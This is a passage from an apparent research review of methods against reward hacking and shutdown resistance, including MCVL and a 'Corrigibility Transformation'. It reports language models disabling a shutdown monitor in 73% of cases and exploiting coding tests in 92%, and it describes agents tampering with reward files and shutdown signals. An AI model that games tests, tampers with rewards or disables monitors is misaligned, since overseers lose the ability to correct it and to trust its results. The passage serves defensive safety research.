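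In the satisfaction file example, suppose the assistant has learned from clean data that rewriting the file is worth 2 and booking a ticket is worth 8. It then rewrites the file and sees a reward of 12. A copy trained on this experience would start rewriting the file regularly. The current estimate for rewriting is still 2, below the 8 for booking a ticket, so the assistant would discard the experience.

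This check doesn't require the corruption to affect all actions equally, so in principle it could handle a sandbox where tampering benefits only the attempt that caused it. It depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. If they are within ε of the true return for both copies, the agent never accepts an experience that makes the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε, because one copy's score could be at most ε too high and the other's at most ε too low.

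To form good estimates, the agent needs some initial data without reward hacking. In a box-moving task, 300 steps of training on clean data were enough for every run to avoid the hack. With no clean data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learning algorithm. Opryshko and colleagues collected clean data from versions of four gridworlds with the hack removed. For three simulated robots, random movements provided clean enough data because they rarely triggered the planted flaws. One flaw gave a robot arm 50 extra points for staying in a small area for 15 consecutive steps.

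A simpler method did almost as well as MCVL. Opryshko and colleagues trained a model of the reward on the initial data, then froze it and used its predictions in place of observed rewards, without checking any experiences. This agent matched one trained on true rewards in five of the seven tasks. The sixth task tests whether an agent behaves properly when its supervisor is absent. There, 9 of the simpler method's 10 runs did worse than the worst run with true rewards, while MCVL avoided the problem. The seventh task didn't allow a fair comparison. Much of the protection in these tasks therefore came from having clean initial data.

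MCVL made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The slowdown would probably be far greater for a large language model, since each check means training two copies. MCVL would also need to be adapted to work with GRPO, because GRPO learns from fresh attempts, whereas MCVL selects which experiences to add to a store that the agent reuses. MCVL can't correct a reward that was badly chosen from the start. If the initial data already favor circling for points in a boat race, the agent's estimates will favor it too.

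### Rewarding a choice before the agent carries it out

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) addresses a broader problem, in which an agent resists shutdown or correction because either would stop it from achieving its goal. Under the paper's method, the agent chooses with every action whether to accept or refuse updates from its developers. The method changes the agent's goal by making its reward the action's predicted long-run value if the agent refused every update, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent is myopic, and it gets this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

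For example, suppose a robot can go straight to its target or first take a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Going straight is worth 10 if nobody shuts the robot down, and the detour is worth 8. Under the original goal, going straight and accepting the signal is worth only 5 because of the risk of shutdown. After the transformation, going straight is worth 10 and the detour is worth 8 whether or not the robot accepts shutdown, and accepting adds a bonus of 0.1. The best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept shutdown if the signal comes.

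The timing of the reward also removes an incentive to tamper, because the agent receives the reward for an action before that action changes its goal or the way its success is measured. Hudson proves that this holds even if the agent has learned to value the reward itself rather than the behavior the reward was meant to encourage.

Hudson also shows that a goal can be safe against every such misunderstanding only if it is myopic and its reward depends on nothing but the current state and the chosen action. This result assumes that for every action there is another that differs only in making the agent more likely to end up with some particular goal. If the reward depended on the outcome, an agent that valued the reward itself could choose the version of an action that also changed how the outcome would be scored. True approval meets Hudson's condition, but test results don't, because they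 depend on the action's outcome.

Unlike a scheme in which a person approves every action in advance, this one doesn't make the agent wait, because the reward comes from a "critic", a part of the agent's network that predicts long-run value. But if the critic learns from rewards recorded after each action, it could learn from an edit to the satisfaction file that rewriting the file is worth 12 points. The next time, it would give the agent those 12 points in advance. Hudson's theorem covers an agent's incentive to change its goal or its critic, but doesn't guarantee that the critic learned from uncorrupted data.

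So far, the evidence from language models comes from giving them instructions, not from training them. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that they would be shut down if a monitor detected that they intended to do so. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when their instructions described the transformed goal. With those instructions, they still tried to exploit the tests in 92% of cases, because the transformation doesn't correct the original goal.

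### When decoupling is the better choice

| Method | What it requires | What it leaves open | Tests with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | A supervisor who can score actions not taken, and corruption that affects all queries about equally | Mistakes by the supervisor, and harm from a single act | None published |
| Grader isolation and repair | Finding the routes to the grader | Incomplete tests and undiscovered routes | Used in training |
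| MCVL | Clean initial data and time to train copies | Rewards that were wrong from the start | None in the published experiments |
| Corrigibility Transformation | Accurate predictions of long-run value | Corrupted data behind those predictions | Instructions only |

For a coding agent that learns from test results, isolation and repair are better choices than decoupling. Decoupling would require replacing tests with a different kind of feedback, while Lu and colleagues used repair to nearly eliminate hacking in their setting and kept the tests. If a judge model supplies the scores, isolation is still the sensible first step, because the judge can usually run somewhere the agent can't reach.

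Decoupling is more useful when a supervisor can score proposals but the scores have to pass through systems that the agent can change. For example, an assistant that manages a company's computers might need access to the database of employees' ratings of its work to do its job. It also works in one lasting environment, where a change to the database could affect every later rating in the same way. Such a change is closer to the corruption decoupled approval can handle than a rewritten test in a disposable sandbox is.

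Decoupling could also serve as a backup for an isolated judge, in case the designers missed a way for the agent to tamper with the scores. It would add little work if the judge already scored each step without seeing its consequences, as in MONA. But training could still reinforce a command that raises its own score if the agent used it often enough.
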